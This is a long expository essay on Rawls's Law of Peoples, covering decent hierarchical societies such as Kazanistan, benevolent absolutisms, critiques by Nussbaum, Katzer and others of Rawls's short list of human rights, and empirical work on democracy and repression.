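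A government could evade this duty by preventing people from voicing their objections. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, points out that the case for respecting decent societies depends heavily on dissent, yet Rawls left freedom of expression and peaceful assembly off his list of human rights. Shang argues that Rawls's description of decent societies therefore covers both those that answer their critics and those that repress them, and proposes treating these as separate types. Rawls could reply that a society whose government silences its critics has no decent consultation hierarchy, even if it honors every right on his list, and is therefore a benevolent absolutism rather than a decent society.

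### Benevolent absolutism

If Kazanistan's rulers abolished the consultation bodies and changed nothing else, the country would become a benevolent absolutism and lose its place in the Society of Peoples. Other societies still could not impose sanctions on it, because Rawls ruled out sanctions against any society that honors human rights.

Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, finds this position awkward. Well-ordered peoples want all societies to become well-ordered, but Rawls did not provide for either assisting or pressuring a benevolent absolutism. Such a society could accept all eight principles of the Law of Peoples and still remain outside the society of well-ordered peoples.

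One remedy is to tolerate benevolent absolutisms too. Maffettone (2016), in *Should We Tolerate Benevolent Absolutisms?*, argues that the best version of Rawls's case for tolerating decent peoples gives no conclusive reason not to tolerate benevolent absolutisms. Huseby disagrees because he thinks denying people any part in political decisions is oppression that liberal peoples should not tolerate. He admits that decent societies also withhold important rights, but says their members can express dissent, which makes reform possible in the long run.

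Huseby would instead exclude benevolent absolutisms more clearly. He considers a ninth principle requiring societies to be well-ordered, but doubts that breaking it would justify sanctions. He therefore proposes a human right to meaningful political participation. A consultation hierarchy would satisfy this right, while a benevolent absolutism would violate it and could face sanctions. Some readers, including David Reidy, think Rawls already recognized such a right. Huseby replies that Rawls described benevolent absolutisms as honoring human rights even though they deny their members a political role.

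In *Benevolent absolutisms, incentives and Rawls The Law of Peoples*, Maffettone proposes a milder policy, that liberal and decent peoples should use positive incentives to help benevolent absolutisms become well-ordered. Rawls opposed government subsidies meant to make other peoples more liberal, but a benevolent absolutism could become well-ordered without becoming liberal, by setting up a consultation hierarchy.

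Huseby's distinction is convincing if consultation works as Rawls described it. But if the rulers listen and never change anything, members of a decent society have little more influence than the subjects of a benevolent absolutism, and the case for admitting the first society and excluding the second is much weaker.

### Women's inequality

In *Women and the law of peoples*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2002) objects that Rawls's standard judges the same treatment of women differently depending on where a border lies. If a province in a liberal federation barred women from high office, the federation would have to end the practice as a violation of equal citizenship. But liberal peoples would have to accept the province as an equal if it became independent and met Rawls's criteria, even if it kept the ban.

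Nussbaum argues that Rawls gives no good reason to think liberals cannot justify a much richer set of norms for all societies. She proposes a list of central human capabilities, meaning things every person should be able to do or be. The version in her Tanner Lectures (Nussbaum 2003) includes security against domestic violence, equal property rights, protection from sex discrimination and effective participation in political choices. She treats these as a minimum that justice requires for everyone.

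In the 2002 article she distinguishes justifying these norms from implementing them, and she holds that respect for national sovereignty should rule out intervening to impose them in all but the most extreme cases. She and Rawls therefore disagree less about intervention than about which standards liberals may hold every society to.

Rawls partly answers this in his remarks on groups, such as women, whose human rights a society has long violated. He suggested that people who had suffered these violations might form a majority in the bodies that represent them, and he insisted that the consultation procedure must stop all such violations. In the Kazanistan example, women would then hold most seats in the body that represents them.

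This answer does not cover inequalities that do not violate Rawls's short list of human rights. That list includes formal equality, the rule that similar cases should be treated similarly. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, points out that a court could count a man's testimony for twice as much as a woman's without breaking this rule, if it regarded the two as different kinds of evidence. Men may also do most of the speaking in groups that women belong to, such as congregations, since the third guideline requires only that some representatives come from the group itself.

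Rawls thought that women's equality mattered for relations between societies. In discussing migration, he wrote that the inequality and subjection of women contribute to population pressure, and that such problems can be resolved once women have education and equal political participation. Yet his criteria for decency do not require equal political participation for women.

### Whether any decent people exists

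Rawls claimed that one can coherently imagine a decent nonliberal society, and that liberal peoples should tolerate it if it existed. He did not claim that any such society exists. He added that by very high standards no reasonably just democracy exists either, though some countries come closer than others. The reference entry *Decent societies* (2014) likewise treats a decent people as a theoretical construct that helps to work out what liberal toleration requires.

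This is enough if the aim is only to find the limits of toleration. But Rawls also called the Society of Peoples a realistic utopia, meaning an achievable social world, so decent peoples must at least be possible under real political conditions. He thought they were, and pointed to older Islamic traditions as precedents for Kazanistan.

El Amine (2021), in *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West*, argues that decent nonliberal societies are impossible on Rawls's own account of institutions. Rawls explained the rise of liberalism in the West mainly by institutional conditions, including the diversity that followed the Reformation. He then tacitly gave decent societies the same diversity, a state and a place in the international system of states, so they should become liberal too. In El Amine's view, Kazanistan seems possible only because Rawls built it from Islamic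 values rather than from the institutions of an existing Muslim people.

Rawls could accept part of this argument, since he expected decent peoples to become more liberal over time. A society might remain decent but nonliberal for generations. But if the same causes always lead to liberalism in the end, decent peoples are a passing stage, and it is harder to see why they should have a permanent place in ideal theory.

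Förster looked for decent societies in the real world. She worried that if none existed, Rawls might seem to have invented them to make liberal principles look acceptable to nonliberal societies. Michael Doyle had suggested in 2006 that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and perhaps Bhutan were examples, with Oman the closest match. Chris Brown had suggested Singapore.

Since no country met Rawls's ideal criteria, Förster searched for "aspiring decent" societies, which generally honor the criteria but sometimes fall short. She used reports on the years 2000 to 2009 from the US government, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. After excluding democracies, unstable regimes and serious violators of human rights, she assessed political participation and basic human rights in the nine remaining societies. She did not score the sincere belief of officials because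 she found no satisfactory way to measure it. She also left out peaceful conduct at this stage, treating it as a result of a society's domestic institutions.

| Country | Political participation, 2000–2009 | Human rights, 2000–2009 | Förster's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | An elected council advised the sultan, who alone decided | Generally respected, with weak enforcement of laws against discrimination | Aspiring decent, with deficits |
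| Qatar | A small electorate chose a council that advised on local matters | Generally respected, but the law disadvantaged women | Aspiring decent, with deficits |
| Singapore | All adult citizens could vote, but the ruling party obstructed its opponents | Mostly respected, though many offenses carried caning | Aspiring decent |
| Samoa | Voters elected parliament, but only heads of extended families could stand | Generally good, but domestic violence was common | Close, but fell short |
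| Tonga | Voters chose some members of parliament, while the king and nobles dominated | Women could not own land, and nobles had large advantages | Close, but fell short |
| Brunei | Village representatives could raise concerns with the government | Serious deficits in property rights and formal equality | Fell short |
| Bhutan | The monarchy gave way to an elected parliament | Generally respected but not fully secure | Set aside because it was changing |
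| Bahrain and Kuwait | Not scored | Repeated abuses of detainees, which the authorities seldom punished | Fell short |

The three successes depend on a weak reading of formal equality and a generous test of political participation. A regime could pass the participation test with one channel, such as elections or direct access to the ruler, if it gave people a sufficient role. Förster did not separately test whether governments gave reasoned replies to dissent. Oman's sultan traveled the country each year to hear people's concerns, but unless he owed them an answer, this was closer to petition than consultation. Singapore's ruling party used lawsuits to silence critics, whom a decent government would have to answer.

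Qatar had about 1.8 million residents, of whom 225,000 were citizens, and only 50,000 people could vote in its 2007 municipal elections. Foreign workers needed their employer's consent to leave the country. Rawls meant his emigration requirement for a society's own members, so it covers these workers only if long-term foreign residents count as members.

Huseby lists countries that at times shared important features with benevolent absolutisms, though he calls the list only suggestive. He drew part of it from data on countries where power was highly concentrated and human rights violations were rare. The list includes Oman for several years between 1976 and 1990, and Qatar from 2000 to 2006. Förster, however, regarded Qatar in that period as an aspiring decent society. Deciding between the two classifications requires knowing whether Qatar's advisory council and public debates gave members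 of the society a meaningful role in political decisions, and Rawls never specified how much influence such a role requires.

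## The short list of human rights

A society that consults its members still fails Rawls's test of decency if it violates their human rights. He used this term for fewer rights than most lawyers and activists do. His list covers:

- life, including the means of subsistence as well as physical security;
- liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, with enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
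- personal property;
- formal equality, or treating similar cases alike.

Rawls introduced these rights with the word "among", so he did not present the list as complete, and he later mentioned the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide. The list includes subsistence, which Rawls, following the political philosopher Henry Shue, took to include minimum economic security, because nobody can make sensible use of liberty or property without some economic means. On this view, a government violates human rights if it lets a province starve when it could send grain, even if it imprisons nobody.

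Rawls gave these rights three roles:

1. A society must honor them for its political institutions and legal order to be decent.
2. If it does honor them, other peoples have no justification for forceful intervention, whether by diplomatic and economic sanctions or, in grave cases, by military force.
3. They limit how far peoples may differ from one another.

A people may therefore establish a religion or organize its politics around groups, but it may not keep slaves, whatever its traditions. These human rights bind every society, including outlaw states that reject them.

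Rawls thought that liberal and decent peoples would recognize the rights on the list for different reasons. For a liberal people, they are part of the larger set of rights its citizens have. Members of a decent hierarchical people need them to carry out their duties as group members and to cooperate with one another. Rawls did not base the rights on the equal worth of persons before God or on any theory of human nature, since many decent peoples might reject such a basis as Western. This explains how both kinds of peoples could accept the list, but not why it excludes other rights.

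### Sorting the Universal Declaration

In a footnote, Rawls compared his list of human rights with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948.

| Articles | Main content | Rawls's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All human beings are free and equal in dignity and rights | A liberal aspiration |
| 2 | Everyone has the Declaration's rights without distinction of race, sex, religion or other status | Not mentioned |
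| 3–18 | Life, freedom from slavery and torture, equality before the law, fair trial, privacy, movement, asylum, nationality, marriage, property, religion | Human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation" |
| 19–21 | Free expression, assembly and association, participation in government | Not mentioned |
| 22–23 | Social security, work, equal pay for equal work | Rights to social security and equal pay appear to presuppose specific kinds of institutions |
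| 24–30 | Rest, an adequate standard of living, education, cultural life and general provisions | Not mentioned |

He added the rights in the conventions against genocide (1948) and apartheid (1973), which he regarded as obvious implications of human rights proper.

Rawls never said outright that Articles 19 to 21 are not human rights, but readers infer it because his list stops at Article 18 and he allowed decent peoples to deny their members equal political rights. Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, counts equal dignity, nondiscrimination, full freedom of expression and equal suffrage among the omissions. A decent people must still let its members express dissent during consultation, but Rawls made this a condition of decency separate from human rights.

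Articles 3 to 18 contain far more than the headings of Rawls's list suggest. Even his list goes beyond *ius cogens*, the small body of international rules that states may not set aside by treaty. Katzer notes that these rules are usually thought to prohibit wrongs such as slavery, torture and genocide, but not interference with personal property or liberty of conscience.

The list's demands depend largely on the "questions of interpretation" that Rawls left open. Article 16, for example, gives men and women equal rights in marriage. On any plain reading, a law that let a husband forbid his wife to take paid work would violate it, and a people with such a law would not be decent until they changed it. Yet Rawls imagined Kazanistan reforming women's rights without suggesting that it had violated human rights before the reforms.

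### Kazanistan's reserved offices

Only Muslims may hold Kazanistan's highest political and judicial offices. This conflicts most directly with Article 21, which gives everyone equal access to public service. Rawls leaves that article off his list, but the same problem arises under Articles 7 and 18, which he includes.

Article 7 entitles everyone to equal protection of the law "without any discrimination". Suppose the best candidate for Kazanistan's highest court is a Christian, and the law excludes her because of her religion. Most readers would call this discrimination. To avoid that conclusion, Rawls has to read the article as requiring only that officials apply the law consistently, whatever the law contains. Kazanistan's officials meet that requirement because they exclude all Christians.

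Apartheid makes this narrow reading hard to accept, because a South African official could have applied the racial laws consistently. Rawls could reply that apartheid violated other rights on his list by restricting where black South Africans could live and whom they could marry. But the apartheid convention also condemns laws meant to keep a racial group out of a country's political life. Rawls therefore needs to explain why religious exclusion from high office is tolerable when racial exclusion is not. One plausible distinction, which he did not draw, is that political exclusion violates human rights only when it is part of a system of domination. He might then say that Kazanistan has no such system because its minorities keep most other civic rights.

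Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion and to practice and teach it in public. The Christian candidate may worship as she likes, but she could become eligible for the court by converting to Islam, and a Muslim judge who became a Christian would presumably have to leave it. The state thus penalizes some beliefs. Rawls accepted this and called the arrangement "liberty of conscience, though not an equal liberty". He can read Article 18 as protecting belief and worship but not eligibility for office. However, Article 2 of the Declaration, which he did not mention, grants all its rights without distinction of religion.

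If Rawls takes Articles 3 to 18 at face value, Kazanistan probably violates human rights and so is not decent. If he interprets them narrowly enough for Kazanistan to comply, they add much less to his list than they seem to.

### What social cooperation requires

Rawls called human rights necessary conditions of any system of social cooperation. A society that regularly violates them is held together by force, as a slave economy is. Katzer reports that the Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman considers this the crucial idea behind the list.

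Rawls's view that human rights are necessary for social cooperation readily explains the rights to physical security and freedom from slavery, but liberty of conscience is harder to explain. In a kingdom of ten million people, nearly everyone might belong to one church and willingly obey the law, while the government imprisons the few hundred members of a rival sect. The sect lives under force, but almost everyone else cooperates. If willing participation by most people is enough for social cooperation, the kingdom has it without liberty of conscience, and the list should be shorter than Rawls's.

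Rawls would surely say that the law must be more than force for every member, including those in the sect. But people may also experience the law as force when they have no way to object to it. A stricter idea of cooperation could therefore lengthen his list by adding a right to dissent, or even some part in political decisions. The idea of cooperation leads to Rawls's list only if it requires tolerating the sect but not giving its members a political voice.

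Katzer also argues that even if cooperation requires exactly these rights, this does not show that human rights should protect only the conditions of cooperation. People may have other interests important enough to deserve the same protection.

### Whether a longer list would be parochial

Rawls wrote that nobody can reject the human rights on his list as peculiarly liberal or special to the Western tradition. He seems to have thought nonliberal peoples could make this objection to a longer list.

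The objection might mean that a right is parochial if only one political tradition has accepted it. Katzer replies that Rawls cannot hold this view, because he requires all societies to honor human rights whatever their traditions. The view would also shorten Rawls's list, since a government that had always enforced one religion could dismiss religious liberty as foreign.

Katzer offers a better definition, on which people are parochial if they assume that their own norms suit everyone without examining the reasons for them. A liberal who has considered those reasons carefully and concludes that women everywhere should have the vote is not parochial, even though she grew up in a democracy. Her conclusion may still be wrong, but a critic has to show this by examining her reasons. Avoiding parochialism is therefore not an independent reason to draw the line where Rawls did.

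Some philosophers openly base human rights on liberal values. According to a review of James Griffin's 2008 book *On Human Rights* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Griffin took Rawls's shorter list as a sign that Rawls was looking for rights on which the world's major doctrines overlap. Griffin preferred an "ethnocentric" approach based above all on normative agency, a person's ability to form and pursue her own idea of a worthwhile life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* notes that this kind of approach supports basic freedoms more directly than one based on human needs. But it does not include everything in the Declaration. Griffin left out the right to work, although he included a right to enough income to exercise normative agency.

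### The value of self-determination

Katzer thinks Rawls's remarks on self-determination best explain the list. Rawls thought it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and take part in its public life. Other peoples should therefore leave a society considerable room to run its own affairs.

Katzer develops these remarks into an argument about human rights. Liberal peoples believe that equal citizenship is just for everyone, which gives them a reason to promote it abroad. But members of a decent society may value their own institutions, even unequal ones, and this gives liberal peoples a reason to hold back. Rawls thought that this second reason could outweigh the first. Human rights mark the point at which a society fails to protect its members' good. The second reason then loses its force, because the case for respecting members' attachment to their institutions depends on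 their good.

The argument explains how someone can think Kazanistan unjust and still object to a list of human rights that it would violate. But the argument does not identify exactly which rights a society needs to protect its members' good. It relies on the idea of social cooperation to identify them, so it faces the same difficulty about liberty of conscience.

Katzer also doubts that self-determination is a good reason to reject a longer list. Lawyers and philosophers usually understand self-determination as freedom from coercion. Suppose a United Nations committee regularly criticizes Kazanistan for reserving its highest offices for Muslims. A few governments cite this criticism when they award extra development aid, but Kazanistan keeps the rule. It has faced some pressure and has still decided for itself. Rawls therefore has to make the far more controversial claim that self-determination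 includes freedom from even this mild pressure.

A liberal people might even welcome such pressure on itself, in case an antiliberal party came to power at home. Pietro Maffettone objects that this brings nonideal theory into a choice that belongs to ideal theory, which assumes compliance. Katzer replies that the peoples who choose the longer list intend to comply with it and are only guarding against a foreseeable danger. He concludes that Rawls's way of weighing the considerations is not unreasonable, but that Rawls has not shown that it is unreasonable to support a longer list.

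People may also feel the attachment that Rawls described toward some parts of their society but not others. A Christian in Kazanistan can love her country and want it to remain independent while resenting the rule that bars Christians from its highest court. Her loyalty is a reason for other peoples to respect Kazanistan's independence, but it is hardly a reason to leave equal access to public office off the list of human rights.

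### Agreement among societies

Herr (2022), in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, bases the list on an overlapping consensus that whole societies can reach on human rights proper, like the one between citizens in Rawls's domestic theory. Herr argues that each people would then have a lasting reason to comply, drawn from its own religion or moral tradition. Rawls did not describe an overlapping consensus between peoples, so Herr offers this as a reconstruction of his view.

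Herr concedes that decent peoples support human rights by definition. To show that this support can be genuine, she has to start from an actual doctrine, and she does so with Islam. The legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl found that premodern Muslim jurists protected five necessities: religion, life, intellect, lineage or honor, and property. The Qur'an also rejects compulsion in religion. Herr acknowledges that the classical texts contain no developed doctrine of human rights and that Islamic law has historically condoned violations of them, so her case rests on what modern interpreters can find in the tradition.

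These interpreters arrive at lists that differ somewhat from Rawls's. Abou El Fadl argues that the special value of the human intellect supports freedom of expression and assembly, which Articles 19 and 20 protect. But Herr, citing Talal Asad, writes that Islamic law permits dissenting beliefs as long as nobody expresses them in public to convert others. This falls short of Article 18, which includes the freedom to teach a religion in public. Islam could support a longer or shorter list than Rawls's, depending on the interpretation. Herr also names Buddhist, Confucian and Hindu peoples as possible decent peoples but leaves a full study of their doctrines to later work.

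Peter Jones fears that a list based on agreement would contain hardly any rights worth having. Herr replies that only well-ordered peoples need to agree, so the worst regimes cannot reduce the list to what they will accept. But Rawls had already used human rights to decide which peoples are well-ordered. Agreement among those peoples may make the list more stable, but it cannot show that he chose the correct rights. David Miller objects that the list would leave out rights based on personal autonomy. Herr accepts this but does not consider it a weakness, because many nonliberal doctrines do not treat autonomy as a basic value.

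Agreement also means little if people accept their society's doctrine only because they were indoctrinated. Allen Buchanan and Kok-Chor Tan have raised this worry about decent societies, Buchanan about women in particular. Herr responds with studies of women in Egypt and Morocco who worked for an Islamic society. The Egyptian women did not challenge male leadership, but they taught other women in mosques, where women had not been able to hold public meetings before. The Moroccan women defended family law based on sharia and argued from the Qur'an that women are equal members of the religious community.

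These examples show that women can support an Islamic order thoughtfully and try to change it from within. But the Moroccan women were opposing other Moroccan women, feminists who had launched a mass petition against the family law in 1992. When members of a society disagree in this way, finding support for human rights in its main doctrine does not settle which rights they would choose.

### Rights and intervention

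The American philosopher James Nickel called Rawls's account of human rights "ultraminimalist". According to *Human Rights and Liberal Toleration* (2015), Nickel argued that Rawls was too eager to accommodate illiberal societies and that he confused human rights with rules about coercive intervention. Katzer reports that John Tasioulas likewise reads Rawls as saying that extensive and persistent violations of these rights in principle justify forceful intervention.

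Many philosophers hold that people have human rights simply because they are human. *Are human rights essentially triggers for intervention?* (2009) contrasts this orthodox view with the views of Rawls and Joseph Raz, who explain human rights by their political function in relations between societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the political view with an example, and credits Tasioulas with an argument of this sort. In the example, an asteroid strike leaves New Zealand as the only state on earth, so no other state can intervene there. New Zealanders could still speak of human rights and protect them at home. If they found a few survivors living without a government in Iceland, they would know that human rights governed how to treat those survivors.

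The example shows that intervention is not part of the meaning of "human rights", but Rawls need not have thought it was. Bernstein (2011), in *Law of Peoples*, describes him as looking for a clear meaning of the term that is appropriate for international law. Rawls could let New Zealanders use the term more broadly, since a world with one state needs no Law of Peoples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a short list as a recommendation about what international human rights should be, and describes moderate versions as appealing.

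Katzer thinks the critics have also misread Rawls. Rawls said that forceful intervention is not justified against a society that honors human rights. It does not follow that intervention is justified against every society that violates them. Liberty of conscience is on Rawls's list, but Katzer finds it implausible that protecting the practice of one religion could justify coercive intervention. Rawls himself wrote that states that violate human rights deserve condemnation, but that others may impose forceful sanctions or intervene only in grave cases.

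With this defense, Rawls loses one of the best reasons for a short list. If violating a human right could justify war, there would be good reason to leave equal pay off the list. But if some violations call only for criticism, other governments could criticize a country for unequal pay without threatening anyone. Rawls would then need a different reason for leaving it off. Self-determination is the obvious candidate, but it supports the omission only if it protects a society from official criticism as well as from coercion.

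### Below international practice

According to Herr, Charles Beitz called Rawls "excessively deferential" to decent nonliberal peoples and argued that human rights rest on the reasonable interests of individuals, not those of whole societies. International practice is closer to Beitz's view than to Rawls's. Katzer points out that a large majority of states have ratified the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which includes the rights to free expression and equal suffrage that Rawls left off his list.

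Beitz later developed his own political account of human rights in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009). Such an account need not produce a short list, because governments and international bodies use human rights to evaluate how states treat their people as well as to decide when sanctions are permissible. Many more rights are suitable for evaluating states than for justifying coercion.

Buchanan imagines a society in which a hereditary caste lives permanently in poverty just above subsistence and women have no access to education or politics. He argues that this society would apparently violate no human right on Rawls's list. *Which Rights are Basic Rights?* (Cuffaro 2007), which defends Rawls, quotes the example. Rawls could answer that the society is not decent, because its law does not take account of everyone's fundamental interests. That would exclude it from the Society of Peoples but,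 as with a benevolent absolutism, would not justify sanctions against it, however badly it treated the caste.

Rawls wrote that something like Kazanistan is "the best we can realistically—and coherently—hope for". In *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, Tasioulas (2002) calls this a counsel of despair that we need not accept. Rawls had good reason not to expect every society to become liberal soon. But international human rights standards often state goals that governments have not yet reached, so slow progress is a weak reason to leave a right off the list.

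Rawls's defenders reply that the list is meant to identify only the failures inside a society that may affect its standing among peoples, not everything that justice requires. A Christian who cannot become a judge in Kazanistan still has a claim to equal citizenship, and liberals may think the claim just, even though Rawls did not call it a human right. *Human Rights and Liberal Toleration* similarly argues that Rawls's position is not ultraminimalist and is more complex than Nickel recognized.

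David Reidy, whose argument Katzer discusses, distinguishes human rights that bind every state, with or without its consent, from rights that states accept by treaty. On this view, Rawls's list covers only the first group and leaves the longer lists in place for states that have agreed to them. If Kazanistan had ratified the 1966 covenant, which gives citizens equal access to public service, other parties could object that reserving high office for Muslims breaks the treaty. Rawls's principle that peoples must keep their treaties would support the objection.

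Katzer replies that governments also put informal pressure on states to join human rights treaties and comply with them. Some consider a country's human rights record when they give development aid. The covenant's preamble also describes its rights as belonging to all members of the human family. Rawls thought even mild pressure to adopt liberal standards was incompatible with respecting decent peoples. He could therefore accept longer lists that states freely adopted, but not the current practice of pressing every state to adopt them.

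## Whether rights and peace can last without democracy

Rawls left democratic rights off his list of human rights, so his case for toleration depends on whether a government that does not answer to voters can reliably honor the remaining rights and live at peace with other societies. Historical evidence could count against either possibility.

### Rawls's concession

Some writers hold that only full democratic and liberal rights can prevent violations of human rights. Rawls allowed in a footnote that this may be true, and said that his remarks about decent societies were conceptual, not empirical. He went further in a later passage, conceding that if history and political theory together showed that hierarchical regimes are "always, or nearly always, oppressive", then "the case for liberal democracy is made".

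This makes toleration depend on evidence. If the historical record showed that hierarchical regimes always turn oppressive, liberal governments would have none to tolerate, and Rawls could not reply that his description of Kazanistan is coherent. But he set a high standard of proof. The record would have to be close to uniform, and someone would have to show what about hierarchical rule leads to oppression. Without that explanation, a long run of oppressive hierarchies might be the result of poverty or war.

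Rawls did not say what follows once the case is made. The natural reading is that democracy would become a human right as a means of protecting the rights already on his list. He noted that a 1990 Copenhagen agreement had defended democratic rights in this way, and he sometimes reasoned similarly. He wrote that if a society needs a constitutional regime to prevent famine, insisting on human rights may put pressure on it to move toward one. He therefore had no objection in principle to an instrumental argument, which values democracy for its effects. His position depends on the argument's factual premise being false, or at least unproven.

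### Christiano's argument for a right to democracy

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano published an argument of this kind in 2011. Hallal, in *Some Problems with an Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*, describes and criticizes it. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People have very important rights of personal integrity, including freedom from torture, arbitrary killing and arbitrary detention.
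2. Democracies reliably protect these rights, and nondemocracies reliably violate them.
3. Democracy helps to cause this protection and does not merely accompany it.
4. If one political system protects such rights more reliably than the alternatives, people have a human right to that system.
5. There is therefore a human right to democracy.

Rawls accepts the first premise, since the articles of the Universal Declaration on torture and arbitrary arrest fall within his human rights proper.

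The second premise uses a modest definition of democracy. It requires regular and genuine elections, equal votes, an equal chance to run for office and influence the agenda, freedom of speech and association in political matters, competing parties in the legislature, and the rule of law. Christiano compared countries' scores on Polity IV, which measures how democratic a state is, with their scores on the Political Terror Scale, which measures how often and how severely a state violates integrity rights. More democratic states had fewer and milder violations, even after researchers allowed for other differences between countries.

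To support the third premise, Christiano noted that new democracies begin to protect integrity rights well only after they have had time to mature, which suggests that democracy comes first and better protection follows. He also argued that democracy protects these rights because people can freely object to what the authorities do and so act as a check on them. For example, a newspaper can expose torture in a police station, and an opposition party can campaign on the story.

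The timing makes it unlikely that respect for rights produces democracy, but it does not rule out a common cause. Peter (2015), in *A human right to democracy?*, asks whether the correlation is really with the rule of law. This is hard to answer using Christiano's definition of democracy, because it includes the rule of law. A country that meets the definition may owe its good record more to its courts than to its elections. This matters for Rawls because a decent society has courts that apply the law in good faith but need not have competitive elections. Kazanistan therefore has what it needs if a good record depends mainly on the courts, but not if it depends mainly on the threat of losing office.

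The fourth premise is comparative. Christiano conceded that democracy is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for protecting integrity rights. Hallal gives an example of each point. The United Nations Human Rights Committee found that the Netherlands, which has the top Polity score, had arbitrarily detained a Dutch solicitor, and Singapore scored well on the Political Terror Scale without being a democracy. Hallal then objects to the comparative version. Because democracies differ in their human rights records, he argues, a right to the system with the best prospects would be a right to one particular form of democracy, and countries would lose the freedom to design their own institutions. Christiano could fairly reply that a right to democracy could stop at a level of protection that is good enough, just as a right to enough food does not entitle anyone to the world's most productive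 farms.

Even if all the premises are true, they do not meet the condition in Rawls's concession, since democracies could do much better than nondemocracies on average while a fair number of nondemocracies still did well. Christiano can answer that he never needed Rawls's condition, because people may have a right to the safer system even when the less safe one sometimes works. The disagreement is then about how much risk a people may run for the sake of institutions it values.

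Christiano's later work comes closer to Rawls in practice. Peter reports that Christiano thinks people may waive their right to democracy, so some nondemocratic societies keep their right to self-determination. This could cover a decent people whose members preferred consultation to elections, but it would be hard to know that they did. A consultation hierarchy passes on the views of groups through their representatives, and a Christian or a woman in Kazanistan might refuse to waive a right that most of their neighbors would give up. Christiano also holds that democracy is the only public way to treat the members of a society as equals, and no statistical result would refute that argument.

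### Repression and regime type

Most studies had assumed that each step toward democracy reduces repression by about the same amount. Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, tested this assumption on data from 1976 to 1996, using methods that do not assume a straight-line relationship. One, LOESS, fits a curve piece by piece, using only nearby observations for each piece. Another, binary decomposition, treats the levels of a democracy scale as separate categories. With every measure and method, they found a threshold below which a country's level of democracy made no difference to its human rights violations. Above it, violations fell roughly in a straight line as democracy increased.

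A decent hierarchical people would probably score below the threshold because it need not hold competitive elections. The finding suggests that adding a few elected seats to an assembly would not make such a people less repressive. It also means that the level of democracy cannot explain why some regimes below the threshold have much better records than others. The courts and consultation that Rawls described may be part of the explanation, but the study did not set out to test his idea of decency.

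The threshold also causes some trouble for Christiano, because a country just above it gains very little protection. A right to democracy worth having must therefore require considerably more than the bare minimum. Since the line continues downward past the threshold, the data do not show where that requirement should stop.

Such research has limits as evidence about Rawls's theory. It mostly measures killing, torture and political imprisonment, so a government could score well while it denied a minority religious freedom or let people in one province go hungry. Averages also cannot show what a single well-designed regime could achieve. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* confirms that democracies are less likely than other states to violate human rights, but adds that democratic institutions meant to limit repression sometimes fail to prevent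 torture and sometimes make abuses worse.

How liberal peoples should treat nondemocracies is now a question about most of humanity. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*. About 6 billion people, or 74 percent of the world's population, lived in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. Autocracies' share of people is much larger than their share of countries, partly because India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan count as autocracies. Re: Russia, a publisher of political analysis, reports that 57 of the 92 are electoral autocracies, which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards, and 35 are closed autocracies. Only 7 percent of people lived in liberal democracies.

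A decent hierarchical people would be among the 92, since the report's definition of democracy requires universal suffrage and free competition between parties. The count is therefore an upper limit on how many countries qualify. Nord and colleagues do not test whether autocracy causes abuses, but they record that torture was becoming substantially worse in 33 countries in 2025 and that governments were increasingly using it against political opponents. Members of a decent society must be able to object safely, so this trend probably reduces the number of candidates.

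The same report bears on whether rights are more secure in a democracy. According to Hallal, Christiano and others would say that a nondemocracy with a good record does not secure its members' rights, because its rulers could withdraw them at will. Hallal replies that being likely to violate rights is not the same as having violated them. This is a good reason not to punish a state for what it might do. But a member of that state who wants her children to be safe from arbitrary arrest has reason to care about what future rulers are likely to do. Democracy reduces the risk but does not remove it, since democracies can decline. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005, and the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years.

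### Peace between satisfied peoples

Rawls wanted the peace between peoples to be more than a modus vivendi. Suppose two countries with equally strong navies agree to share a fishing ground, and ten years later one has twice as many ships as the other. The stronger country will now demand a larger share if it kept the agreement only out of fear, but its new ships give it no reason to reopen the terms if it has come to see them as fair. Rawls called the second kind of peace "stable for the right reasons" because it rests partly on the parties' allegiance to the principles behind it.

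Rawls thought peoples could acquire an allegiance to the Law of Peoples through a process he called moral learning. Peoples follow the law for some time, and each sees that the others intend to comply. They come to trust one another and notice that the rules benefit them, and eventually they accept the rules as an ideal of conduct. Rawls compared this with the way people who first accepted religious toleration reluctantly came to believe in it. He regarded his account of moral learning as a conjecture that history would have to confirm.

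Moral learning can begin only if peoples already have little to fight about. Rawls took the idea of a satisfied people from the French theorist Raymond Aron, who distinguished peace by satisfaction from peace by power and peace by impotence. In a peace by satisfaction, no country wants more territory or rule over other populations, whether for resources, to spread its institutions or for the pride of ruling. Rawls argued that liberal democracies meet these conditions. They can get what they lack more easily by trade than by conquest, and they have no state religion to impose on others. Their self-respect comes from their citizens' freedom and the justice of their institutions, and does not depend on being superior to other peoples.

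Rawls thought it would take more than elections to produce satisfied peoples, and he listed five supporting institutions: fair equality of opportunity, especially in education; a decent distribution of income and wealth; work for everyone who needs it, with society as the employer of last resort; basic health care for all; and public financing of elections and public access to information about policy. He hypothesized that peace between democracies becomes more secure as they come closer to having all five.

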